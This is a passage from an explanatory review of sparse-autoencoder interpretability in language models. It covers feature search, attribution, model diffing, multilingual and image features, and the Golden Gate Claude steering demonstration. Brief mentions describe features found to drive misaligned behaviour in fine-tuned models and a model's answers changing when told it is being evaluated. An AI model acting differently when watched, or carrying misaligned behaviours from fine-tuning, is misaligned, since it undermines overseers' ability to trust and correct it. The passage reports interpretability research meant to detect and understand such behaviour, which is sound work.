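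Sonnet also accepts images, and negative prompts mattered most there because some features fire strongly on almost any picture. The team searched with a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and removed every feature that also fired on a photograph of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature then ranked first, followed by two features for San Francisco places and phone numbers and one for landmarks and nature trails.

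They found the feature for unsafe code by using a small dataset instead of a handful of prompts. They collected examples of secure and vulnerable code, trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two using only feature activations, and looked at which features the classifier relied on.

Positive and negative examples can also give a direction without an SAE. Subtracting the model's activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones yields a simple *linear probe*. Templeton and colleagues tried this for a few concepts, using the same examples that had led them to a feature. They looked at the passages that most activated each probe, as they would for a feature, but could not interpret any of the probes. Steering with the probes also failed in most cases, even where steering with the feature had worked. However, each probe came from very few examples, and the team does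 not claim that probes are worse in general.

### Searching by direction

Once a search finds one good feature, its neighbours are easy to find. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two features that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. Features for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, are close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are farther from it, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are farther still.

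Looking at a known feature's neighbors can lead to features that nobody would have thought to write a prompt for. Templeton and colleagues looked near an immunology feature and found groups of features for weakened immune systems, particular diseases, antibodies and vaccines, and a more distant group for legal and social immunity. We can't tell from the distances whether the legal group is nearby because the ideas are related or because English uses the same word for both.

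Comparing the same neighbourhood across all three dictionaries also shows that a larger dictionary can both split existing features and cover new subjects. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary becomes two in the next and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same kind of feature splitting in their one-layer model. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in that neighbourhood of the smallest.

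### Searching by effect on the output

The methods so far find features related to a subject. To find the features behind a particular answer, Templeton and colleagues ranked features by their effect on that answer. One of their test prompts was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Sonnet correctly continues with "Sacramento", and its most likely wrong answer among single-token capitals is "Albany".

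Ablation measures such effects directly, but it needs a separate run of the model for every active feature at every position. With 200 features active on each of 15 tokens, that is 3,000 runs for one short sentence. *Attribution* estimates all these effects together from one run forwards and one backwards:

$$a_i = f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\big(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}} - \ell_{\text{Albany}}\big)$$

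Here ℓ is the logit, or score, of a possible next token. The gradient ∇ measures how sensitive the gap between the scores is to a tiny change in each of the model's activations **x**. Multiplying it by *f*<sub>i</sub>**d**<sub>i</sub>, feature *i*'s contribution to those activations, estimates how much of the gap would disappear without the feature. The estimate assumes that the rest of the model is linear, which it isn't, but it had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured ablation effects across the team's case studies.

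The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. California, Los Angeles and the Lakers are not mentioned in the prompt. A person would probably think of them on the way to the answer, and the model used them too.

Ranking features by activation would have made these hard to find, because the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, the California feature was 97th, and a feature for Los Angeles area codes was 162nd. Eight of the ten features with the highest attributions were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active features.

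The features might have mattered only because they are generally associated with Kobe Bryant. To check this, Templeton and colleagues asked instead about the biggest rival of the team he played for, where the expected answer is Boston. The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as expected for a question that doesn't depend on the state.

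A simpler prompt shows why the most active features can be unhelpful. John says he wants to be alone, and the model had to complete "John feels" with "sad" or "happy". The two features that mattered most to its answer were for wanting to be alone and for sadness. Apart from several that fire on the marker at the start of any text, the most active features included one for the "be" in "want to be" and one for the word "alone". These describe the sentence accurately but reveal little about how the model arrived at "sad".

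The team calls the Kobe Bryant example "somewhat cherry-picked". When they used a different wrong answer for comparison, the ranking sometimes turned up general features for trivia questions or place names. For other prompts, it turned up only features close to the input text or the output word, possibly because the model does the relevant computation in layers before or after the one they studied. Ablation shows that the California feature contributes to "Sacramento", but it doesn't show that the model goes from Bryant to the Lakers to California in that order, as a person might.

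### Narrowing down a label

The team tested a label most carefully with the code error feature described earlier. They typed in only inputs for which the remaining candidate labels predicted different results.

The researchers then broadened the label using examples they had not written themselves. In these, the feature fired on array overflows, plainly false claims such as 1==2, words passed to functions that expect numbers, and programs that exit with an error code. It was also the only concrete example Templeton and colleagues gave of a feature that spans many programming languages. Other features they found for Python code carried over to some extent to Java but not to Haskell.

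In the steering experiment, the team clamped the feature (held it fixed) at three times its highest observed activation to get the false error message, and at minus five times that activation to make the faulty program appear to run. A feature that simply makes error messages more or less likely could also produce both results, but a third result is harder to explain that way. When the team added ">>>", Python's prompt for a new line of code, to the end of the misspelt program and again clamped the feature far below zero, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. The team warns that this result is sensitive to the details of the prompt.

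Another feature in the smallest dictionary responds to functions that add numbers, whatever their names. In a test program that defined a function called "bar", the feature fired on "bar" when the function returned x + y but not when it returned x * y. It also fired when "bar" only called another function that added, but not when that other function multiplied. These results rule out labels such as "plus signs" or "function names".

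The addition feature was also among the ten with the strongest attributions when the model was asked for the result of code that adds. The researchers then gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and clamped the feature at five times its maximum. The model output 3 instead of 2, with the explanation that the function returns the sum of its inputs. The evidence for this label is unusually complete because it covers what the feature responds to, whether the model uses it on ordinary prompts, and how clamping it changes the output.

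Some features are hard to label from a single example. One kind fires on a particular position in a list, whether the items are numbers, letters or first names. In a prompt made up of several lists, these features don't fire on the first line, probably because the model can't yet detect the list pattern.

### Which concepts have a feature

A search may also find nothing. To see how often this happens, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote a description of each feature from its examples, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept. For Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely qualify, while "mid-20th century physicists" would be too general.

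Sonnet can name every London borough and dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the test selects candidate features by activation, the same ranking that put the California feature 97th, and because a poor description could cause the test to miss an existing feature.

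Whether a concept gets its own feature depends heavily on how often it appears in text. The team checked this for 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They counted how often each name occurred as a separate word, which overcounts names that have other meanings, such as the element lead. Common elements almost always had a feature, and rare ones usually did not. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts.

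If a dictionary has *N* working features, a concept has a roughly even chance of having its own feature when it makes up slightly less than 1/*N* of the text. For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than one token in 12 million. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features, and the amount of text needed to train it would probably grow in proportion. The cause is less certain. The SAEs' training text closely resembled Sonnet's, so a rare concept may lack a feature because it was rare in the SAEs' training text or because it was rare in Sonnet's.

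A missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept, because the model may represent the concept by combining other features. A feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Templeton and colleagues also thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in Sonnet. Finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did, so they concluded that the field needs far more efficient methods.

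### Searching by label

Prompt searches require access to the model while it runs. Users can also search the feature labels, as they can on Neuronpedia. In *ConceptViz*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built a visual tool around this approach for Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs they used have 16,384 features for each of the model's 26 layers, or about 426,000 in all.

The user types a concept, and the tool converts it and every feature label into lists of 3,072 numbers that represent their meanings. It ranks the layers by how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 labels closest to the concept each contains. The user picks a layer, browses its labels on a map that places similar ones together, and opens a page for any feature. The page adds a chart to the usual dashboard, comparing two rankings of the same passages, one by how strongly the feature fires and the other by how close each passage is in meaning to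 the label. If the label is good, the rankings roughly agree. A passage that activates the feature strongly but has little to do with the label suggests that the label is incomplete.

In one trial, a user searched for "plant" and found a feature labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The chart highlighted a passage that strongly activated the feature but was far from the label in meaning, because it used "plant" to mean a factory. The user concluded that the feature mainly recognises the word "plant", though it is also associated with botany. Steering supported the association with botany. Turning the feature up made a story about a garden mention more plants, and turning it down made the story drift away from them.

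Another user started from a superhero feature and looked for others that fired on the same names. Three of them belonged to unrelated groups of labels, and when the user opened one, its strongest examples had nothing in common. A fourth was more informative because it fired on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user took it to represent characters from entertainment franchises rather than heroes in general.

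Twelve computer science students tried the tool and gave its parts average scores between 4.4 and 4.7 out of 5 for usefulness. These scores don't measure whether the students identified features correctly, and the study did not compare the tool with an ordinary dashboard site. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the tool depends on the quality of the automatic labels. A feature with a wrong label may never appear in the search results, so users may never open its page and see its charts. EleutherAI's feature for female pronouns, which a language model could not label from its examples, would be hard to find this way.

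### Comparing collections of text

All these searches start with a concept or a prompt. A newer approach starts with two collections of text and looks for features that fire more often on one than the other. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, call this data-centric interpretability because the aim is to learn about the texts and the models that wrote them, not the model that contains the features.

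They pass every text through a single "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, which has an SAE with 65,536 features. For each text they record the highest activation that each feature reaches on any token, and reduce this to whether the feature fired at all. Every text then has a checklist of tens of thousands of possible properties. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of texts in a collection on which feature *i* fires, the features of interest are those with the largest values of

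$$p_i(\text{target}) - \max_k\, p_i(\text{other}_k),$$

which are the features more common in the target collection than in any of the others. A language model writes fresh labels for the top 200 and sums them up in at most ten hypotheses. Another language model then reads the original texts and counts how often each hypothesis holds.

Their best-known comparison used the answers that Grok-4, a model xAI released in 2025, and nine other leading models of the time gave to 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in the question 20 percentage points more often than the others and invited further conversation 46 points more often. One prompt was a riddle about eggs in a carton that ended by asking how many had left the basket. Grok-4 replied that the riddle never mentions a basket and went through several possible meanings of the question.

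The same method can test the effect of a single instruction. When Jiang and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated and gave it programming problems, structured thinking became 19 points more common in its answers, and formal definitions 18 points more common. They also compared five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and found that answers discussed trade-offs steadily more often and began to offer personalised follow-up with GPT-4.1.

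Their most thorough case concerns Tülu 3, an open model made by further training Llama 3.1 8B on example conversations. They searched 10,000 of these conversations for pairs of features, one in the prompt and one in the response, that occurred together more often than chance would predict. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt were paired in this way with a feature for "hope" in the response. The pairing came from maths problems whose answers contained "I hope it is correct", a phrase from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the training data.

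Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts to test whether Tülu 3 had learned to use the phrase. It used the phrase mainly on problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes on programming questions of the same form. The ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never used it. This is better evidence than the Grok-4 comparison because the features led to a prediction about new prompts that the researchers could check without the SAE. A language model that read the same data directly had not found the pattern.

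In tests, using SAE features to compare collections of texts cost between a half and an eighth as much as asking a language model to list the differences, and found larger differences on average. Features can also capture properties of a text that aren't stated in it. In a search for "model stuck in repetitive loop", a standard search method returned a text about loops, while the SAE method returned a text that kept repeating itself.

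The advantage over language models is disputed. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) re-implements the method and finds that simpler approaches can perform comparably. It also gives the reader model the prompt, whereas the original comparison covered only the responses. The prompt matters because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

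Another limit of such comparisons is that the features belong to Llama, so the Grok-4 result describes Grok-4's writing but not its internal workings. The advantage is that the method also works on models whose developers don't publish their weights, for which outsiders can't make dashboards.

### Comparing models from the inside

When the weights are available, researchers can compare the models themselves, which they call *model diffing*. They usually compare a model before and after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Features that fire more strongly after fine-tuning are candidates for what the training changed. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, researchers have intervened on these candidates and identified some that are responsible for misaligned behaviour in fine-tuned models.

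A feature may differ because the model changed or because the SAE saw different text. The review describes a remedy from 2024, in which researchers train an SAE on the original model and then continue its training in stages. They first use the original model with the fine-tuning text, then the fine-tuned model with the original text, and finally the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning text. A feature that shifts when only the model is new is a better candidate for an effect of fine-tuning than one that shifts when only the text is new.

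*Crosscoders* learn a single set of features for both models, so there is no need to match two dictionaries. Each feature has a separate direction for each model. If that direction has almost no length in one model, that model probably doesn't use the feature. Most published work compares a model with its own fine-tuned version, but *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different designs. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) addresses fine-tuning so narrow that standard crosscoders miss the small changes it makes.

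*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) combines several of these searches. It starts with an SAE for a text-only model and adapts it to a version of the model that also accepts images. It first selects the features that changed and that respond more to images than to text. Among these, it looks for features that fire differently on contrasting examples of one task, such as reading text in a picture or judging where objects are, and then tests them by ablation and steering. The contrasting examples serve the same purpose as the photograph of Taylor Swift in the Sonnet study, but here the comparison between models has already shortened the list of features to search.

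## Features that respond across languages and to images

The examples Templeton and colleagues printed for the Golden Gate Bridge feature are all in English and all contain the bridge's name, so a reader can't tell from them whether the feature represents the bridge or the English words for it. New inputs that keep the subject and change everything else can help settle this, such as translations, which remove the English spelling, and photographs, which remove the words altogether.

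### The bridge in six languages

Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. They deleted any English in brackets, because the bridge's English name could have activated the feature by itself. In all six sentences, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. They offer this as a basic check on sensitivity, which they could not measure rigorously. The sentences suit that purpose because Wikipedia's editors wrote them without knowing about the feature.

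The sentences name the bridge in different ways. The Greek one spells "Golden Gate" phonetically in Greek letters, and the Japanese and Korean ones include a similar phonetic version. The Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese sentences translate the meaning instead. The Vietnamese name, *Cầu Cổng Vàng*, is word for word "bridge gate golden". A feature that recognised only the sound or spelling of the English name would have missed the translated names.

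The check is less informative about what else the feature might respond to. Averaging over a sentence favours features that stay active throughout it, so a feature for the word "bridge", which fires on one or two tokens, had little chance of ranking first. All six sentences are also about the Golden Gate Bridge. A Korean sentence about the Bay Bridge, which links San Francisco to Oakland, would show whether the feature still responds differently to the two bridges outside English.

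The SAE's training text probably included all six languages, because it closely resembled Sonnet's. The result is still informative about the model. An SAE could learn one feature for the bridge in English and another for the bridge in Korean. Merging them would barely reduce the sparsity penalty, since a passage seldom mentions the bridge in both languages. If the model used unrelated directions for the two, merging would also worsen the reconstruction, because each feature reconstructs activations along only one direction. A single feature that responds to the bridge in both languages therefore suggests that the model uses a similar direction for both.

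### Features tied to a word or a notation

Other features depend much more on the specific wording. Two features active on the prompt about John are labeled "the word 'alone'" and "wanting to be alone". All the printed examples for the first contain the word "alone", while those for the second include "I just need space to think". Only the second label implies that its feature will also fire on a French sentence with the same meaning.

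Script features are even less able to transfer. The Arabic feature in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model helps predict the next piece of Arabic script, which would be useless in a Russian sentence. However many concepts its languages share, a multilingual model needs some features like this because it eventually has to write a word in a particular language.

Some Python features also partly carried over to Java but not to Haskell. These features respond to basic elements of code, and together they resemble the syntax highlighting in a text editor. Java's loops, assignments and function calls resemble Python's, whereas Haskell's notation is closer to mathematics. Templeton and colleagues had selected these features mainly for firing on Python. They suspect that more abstract features respond to more programming languages, as the code error feature does.

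Choosing features because they fire on Python favours those tied to Python, so this result doesn't show that most code features are specific to one language. A search using matching examples in several languages might find features that fire across them. The display also showed only whether each feature fired, not how strongly, so some of the apparent transfer to Java could be weak activations.

### Testing a text-only dictionary on pictures

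A model that accepts images can convert each one into a series of tokens and process them alongside the text. LLaVA, an open model, combines the image and text tokens into one sequence. Each image token has its own activations, so researchers can run an SAE on them as they would for text tokens.

Sonnet's SAEs were trained without image activations, and Templeton and colleagues call such inputs "*dramatically* off-distribution". The bridge feature still fires on pictures of the bridge, and the features for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure also fire on relevant pictures. The team saw this as grounds for optimism that SAE features would remain meaningful on inputs unlike their training data, but stressed that the evidence was very preliminary.

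Two features for computer security gave less predictable results. One responds to discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system, and to images of hidden cameras, concealed audio recorders, jewellery with a USB drive inside and advertisements for keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. The other, a feature for unsafe code, also responds to pictures of people bypassing security measures.

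These pictures suggest broader labels than the text did. For example, "a concealed means of access or surveillance" might cover a hidden camera, which "backdoors in software" does not. A reader could test the broader label by typing a description of a hidden camera. They would have little reason to try this if they had seen only the text examples.

Pictures also need a comparison that the Wikipedia sentences did not, which is why the team used the photograph of Taylor Swift to filter out features that fire on almost any image. One plausible cause of such features is a constant difference between image and text activations. Suppose that an image token's activations are **c** + **g**, where **c** depends on what the picture shows and **g** is the same for every picture. Using **w**<sub>i</sub> for the detector of feature *i* and *b*<sub>i</sub> for its entry in **b**<sub>e</sub>, the feature's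 value before the ReLU is

$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{b}_d)+b_i \;=\; \big[\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{b}_d)+b_i\big]+\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}.$$

The last term is the same for every picture. If it is large, the feature fires on every picture, and training the SAE on text alone does not penalize this. Features with this problem can be identified by checking which ones fire on an unrelated photograph.

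However, a filter that uses a single portrait would still pass some misleading features, such as those that respond to any outdoor scene or to anything large and red. The 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, another red suspension bridge, would be a stricter comparison.

Another limitation is that the team chose the pictures by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. The pictures therefore can't show how often the bridge feature fires on pictures of the bridge, or what share of the pictures that activate it show the bridge. The bridge result is still hard to attribute to luck, because the matching feature ranked first among about 12 million active features and the next two concerned San Francisco. The pictures of hidden cameras are weaker evidence for the backdoor feature's label. They show that the feature responds to some relevant pictures, but a different collection might have included pictures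 that activate it and don't fit the label.

A dictionary trained only on text also has no chance to learn features specific to images. It can reconstruct Sonnet's activations for a photograph only from features it learned from text, and whatever those features miss becomes reconstruction error. The bridge feature's response therefore shows that Sonnet's activations for the photograph partly match its activations for text about the bridge, but not how much of Sonnet's representation of the photograph has a counterpart in text.

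A feature that fires on a picture also may not affect what the model writes about it. The steering experiments with the bridge feature used text prompts. Other models provide some evidence of such an effect. According to *SAVERA* (2026), Pach and colleagues changed the output of a multimodal language model by intervening on SAE features in its vision encoder, the part that processes images.

### How much Claude 3.5 Haiku shares between languages

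A model could recognise the Golden Gate Bridge with a feature shared across languages and still work out its answers separately in each one. Testing this requires following several features through the steps that lead to an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a later model than the Sonnet in the 2024 study. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time, and they activated a concept of largeness. The model expressed that concept in the language of the question.

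The features came from a transcoder covering all the model's layers. The researchers assigned 27 of them to the multilingual groups in their account of the calculation. Of these, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three. Counting active features alone would make the three calculations look more alike than they were.

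Interventions gave stronger evidence that the shared features affect the model's output. When the researchers suppressed the features for opposites and substituted features for synonyms, which they had found using an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. Replacing the features for small size with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot", again in the appropriate language. When the researchers replaced the features that track the language of the prompt, the model answered the same question in a different language.

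The synonym experiment required six times the features' natural activation, though the answer began to change at about four times in every language. The similar thresholds are consistent with a shared mechanism. But an effect that appears only at unnatural strengths may not reflect everything the model normally does, and the experiment may have left out other features.

To see how common sharing is, the researchers took paragraphs on many subjects and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each pair they recorded the sets *A* and *B* of features that fired anywhere in the two versions, and calculated

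$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If each version activates 400 features and the two share 160, the overlap is 160 out of 640 distinct features, or 0.25. The researchers used pairs of unrelated paragraphs as a baseline, because some features would fire on almost any two texts.

Features overlapped most between languages in the middle layers, while those near the beginning and end of the model were much more specific to one language. This makes sense because the model has to recognise words in one language at the start and produce words in one language at the end. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially clear for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

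Although much of the calculation was common to all three languages, English behaved like a default for output. The shared features for "large" affected the English word more directly than its translations, which relied more on additional features for saying the word in a particular language.

This measure of overlap counts a feature as active however weakly it fires, so irrelevant activations could affect it. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), two Anthropic researchers, noticed in *Circuits Updates* that overlap between translations increases with the length of the text. Longer texts might accumulate more irrelevant activations, or the model might build up a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads. To distinguish these explanations, they compared the first and last sentences of paragraphs in English and French. Sentences don't on average get longer through a paragraph, so if irrelevant activations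 explained the increase, overlap should be about the same in the first and last sentences.

When the paragraphs were translations of each other, their last sentences overlapped more than their first. For unrelated paragraphs, the pattern reversed. Both results fit with the model's features becoming more specific to the subject as it reads. The second might also have a simpler cause, since unrelated paragraphs could share features for the beginning of a text. Jermyn and Gurnee published the work as an informal update and asked readers to treat it like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

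### Shared grammar and language-specific features in other models

Studies of open models have also found shared features for grammar. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports SAE features in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B for number, gender and tense that work in many languages. When the researchers ablated only the multilingual features, grammatical classifiers performed almost at chance across languages. If each language had its own complete set of features for these concepts, the classifiers should still have been able to use those. The researchers also used the shared features to change particular aspects of the model's translations.

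Studies that don't use SAEs have also found evidence of sharing across languages, which makes it less likely that the sharing is a product of SAE training. In Gemma 2B, one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) writes a signal for whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. *On the Similarity of Circuits Across Languages* reports that this signal has the same direction in English and Spanish, and that intervening on it flips the model's predictions in Spanish. *The Same but Different* compares English and Chinese and also finds evidence of common circuits.

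*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes models retrained on different mixtures of languages. The models formed shared representations even without English, and even when no language dominated the data. Languages may therefore share features for reasons other than the model routing them through English, although English dominates the training data of many models and may influence how they express a shared concept. The researchers could also change the output language by intervening on a small set of language features in the final layers.

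Other features are specific to one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identifies them by how often they fire. Most appear in the middle to late layers, and they affect how well the model performs in a language and which language it writes. They can also be used to identify the language of a text about as accurately as fastText, a widely used text classifier.

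A model that shares features across languages can still perform worse in some of them. *Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines questions that require several facts in sequence, like the Kobe Bryant question. In languages with less training data, a common set of attention heads fails to pass information along the chain to the neurons that hold the relevant knowledge. Fine-tuning only those heads substantially improved the answers. A feature dashboard would probably not reveal this fault, because it shows where a concept is active but not how attention moves information between tokens. For example, a model could have a California feature that works in every language and still fail to connect California with Sacramento in some of them.

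### SAEs trained on text and images together

Later studies of vision-language models include images in the SAE's training data. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained SAEs for open models on 1.5 billion tokens, mixing image and text tokens in each batch. SAEs trained this way can learn features that activate only on images, which the Sonnet SAEs could not learn because they were trained only on text.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compares the features in LLaVA 1.5 that are most active on pictures of a subject with those most active on text about it, using subjects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For most of the subjects examined, the top 1% of features for pictures overlapped with the top 1% for text. Two random selections of that size would share only about 1% of their features, but features that fire on almost everything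 could also create an overlap. Comparing pictures of one subject with text about another, such as zebras and teapots, would help to rule this out. The study presents its LLaVA results as exploratory, so they don't give a reliable figure for how many features are multimodal.

An SAE can also miss representations that a model shares between images and text. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) examines CLIP and three similar models, which turn a whole image or caption into a single vector and place matching images and captions close together. Standard SAEs trained on these vectors still tend to learn separate features for images and text. The paper also tests an alternative based on *matching pursuit*, which selects features one at a time, subtracting each feature's contribution before selecting the one that best explains what is left. Given a picture of a zebra and the caption "a zebra in the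 savannah", this method may first select features specific to images or to text, but later selections converge on shared features for the zebra.

This would be expected if images and text differ by a roughly constant amount, which would also explain why some features fire on every picture. Once the first few features account for that difference, the remainder is similar for both. An SAE trained only on text can't reveal image-specific features, while a standard SAE trained on both may split a concept into separate image and text features even though the model represents it in a shared way. The number of shared features a study finds therefore depends on its SAE as well as on the model.

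## Golden Gate Claude and steering as a test of a feature's label

The example texts on a dashboard show what a feature detects, but not how it affects the output, which depends on how the model's later layers respond to the feature's direction. Templeton and colleagues tested the bridge feature's effect by changing its value while Claude 3 Sonnet was running and reading the model's answers.

Templeton and colleagues also took the examples from the Pile and Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, rather than from the conversations with an assistant on which Anthropic fine-tuned Sonnet. A dashboard may therefore fail to show what a feature responds to when people use the model in conversation. The steering experiments, however, used the conversational format.

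### How to clamp a feature

Clamping a feature means holding it at a chosen value *c*. At the layer where the SAE works, the procedure for each token is:

1. Run the SAE on the activations **x** to get the reconstruction **x̂**, and record the error **e** = **x** − **x̂**.
2. Replace the feature's activation *f*<sub>i</sub> with *c* and leave every other feature alone.
3. Decode the edited features into a new reconstruction.
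4. Add the error back and pass the sum to the rest of the model.

Templeton and colleagues did this at every token, in the user's question as well as the model's answer. In symbols, the later layers receive

$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + (c - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

The other features and the error stay the same, so the procedure moves the activations at that layer along only one direction. Keeping the error matters because the reconstruction could miss up to 35% of the variance in Sonnet's activations. If the researchers had used the reconstruction alone, a change in the answer might have come from the missing variance instead of the feature.

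At every token where the feature is inactive, clamping adds the same vector, *c***d**<sub>i</sub>. Setting *c* to zero ablates the feature. Researchers can also choose a negative *c*, although the encoder never produces negative activations. The repaired computer program described earlier came from clamping a feature to a negative *c*.

Templeton and colleagues measured *c* in multiples of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data. They typically tried values between −10 and 10, and usually had to go beyond the observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because steering changes one feature at a time, whereas a feature normally fires together with several related ones. The bridge feature, for example, fires alongside features for the word "bridge" and for famous landmarks. An extreme value for one feature may make up for the absence of the others. Another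 possible explanation is that the feature has only a weak effect at its natural strength. Clamping the whole group at ordinary values would help separate these explanations.

At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically repeats one token indefinitely. A likely cause is that most language models rescale their activations to a standard size before each layer reads them. As *c* grows, the added vector swamps everything else:

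$$\frac{\mathbf{x} + c\,\mathbf{d}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{x} + c\,\mathbf{d}_i\rVert} \;\to\; \frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert}.$$

Later layers then receive almost the same input at every position, whatever the text, so they have little basis for predicting anything but the same token again.

### Twenty-four hours of Golden Gate Claude

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature at 10 times its maximum activation, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They also clamped a feature for transport infrastructure, which fires on trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, at five times its maximum. The model then mentioned a bridge in an answer where it otherwise would not have.

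The paper appeared on 21 May 2024. Anthropic released a public version of the bridge experiment two days later, according to the online chronology *Timeline of Claude*. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, describes the release as a research demonstration. The altered model was online for 24 hours, and visitors to the company's chat site could switch to it by clicking a bridge logo.

The model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024) reports in *Golden Gate Claude*, a note on his weblog, that he asked it for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which it connected to the bird's orange colour.

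Anthropic stressed that it had not asked the model to role-play, added hidden instructions to its prompts or trained it further. It called the intervention "a precise, surgical change". That description is fair for the edit, which follows a single direction, but poor for the result, because the bridge came up in answers to most questions.

The experiment is good evidence for the label because it tested a prediction. Researchers had chosen the label from texts in which the feature was active. They then activated the feature where it was normally inactive, and the model's answers still fitted the label. The answers were also specifically about the Golden Gate Bridge. If the direction represented San Francisco or large structures in general, they would probably have covered a wider range of subjects. The result also shows that the model's later layers respond to the direction.

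Steering doesn't show what the feature does at ordinary strengths. Sonnet doesn't normally call itself a bridge, even when a user asks about the bridge and the feature is presumably active. In such a conversation, the feature might help the model recall facts about the bridge, make the words "Golden Gate" more likely, or matter only in combination with other features. Ablation and attribution on ordinary prompts give better evidence about this, as in the Kobe Bryant example.

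The model's claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge also goes beyond the feature's label. From the label, one would expect the model to talk about the bridge, but not to change its identity. A plausible explanation is that clamping affects every token, including those that refer to the assistant. The later layers would then receive a strong bridge signal where the model computes who is speaking.

The demonstration also does not show that steering requires an SAE. Templeton and colleagues tried steering with the linear probes described earlier in seven cases. The probes failed in five but did about as well as the feature in the other two. The team had picked these cases because steering with the feature worked, so the comparison favours features.

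### Side effects on other subjects

A few striking conversations can't show how reliably a feature's label predicts the effect of steering. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) measured this for 29 of Sonnet's features related to social bias and politics. The researchers tested each feature at nine steering strengths between −20 and 20, using two sets of knowledge questions, a benchmark called BBQ that measures nine kinds of social bias, and opinion questions about abortion and immigration. All the tests were multiple choice, and the model answered each question ten times.

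For all 29 features, steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on the knowledge scores, but the scores fell sharply outside that range. The post refers to the May paper for details of its method. If the two use the same units, the setting that made the model call itself a bridge was twice the maximum of that range.

Within the range, some features did what their labels suggest. Raising a feature labelled "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, and raising one for left-wing ideologies reduced them by 47%. Other effects were much harder to predict:

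| Feature raised from −5 to 5 | Effect on the labelled subject | Effect on another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score up 10% | Age bias score up 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers up 50% | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |

The immigration feature changed the anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. Someone who wanted to influence those answers and chose a feature by its label would have passed over the pro-life feature, which had a larger effect. The pro-life feature doesn't appear to fire in discussions of immigration, so a reader could not have predicted this effect from its example texts.

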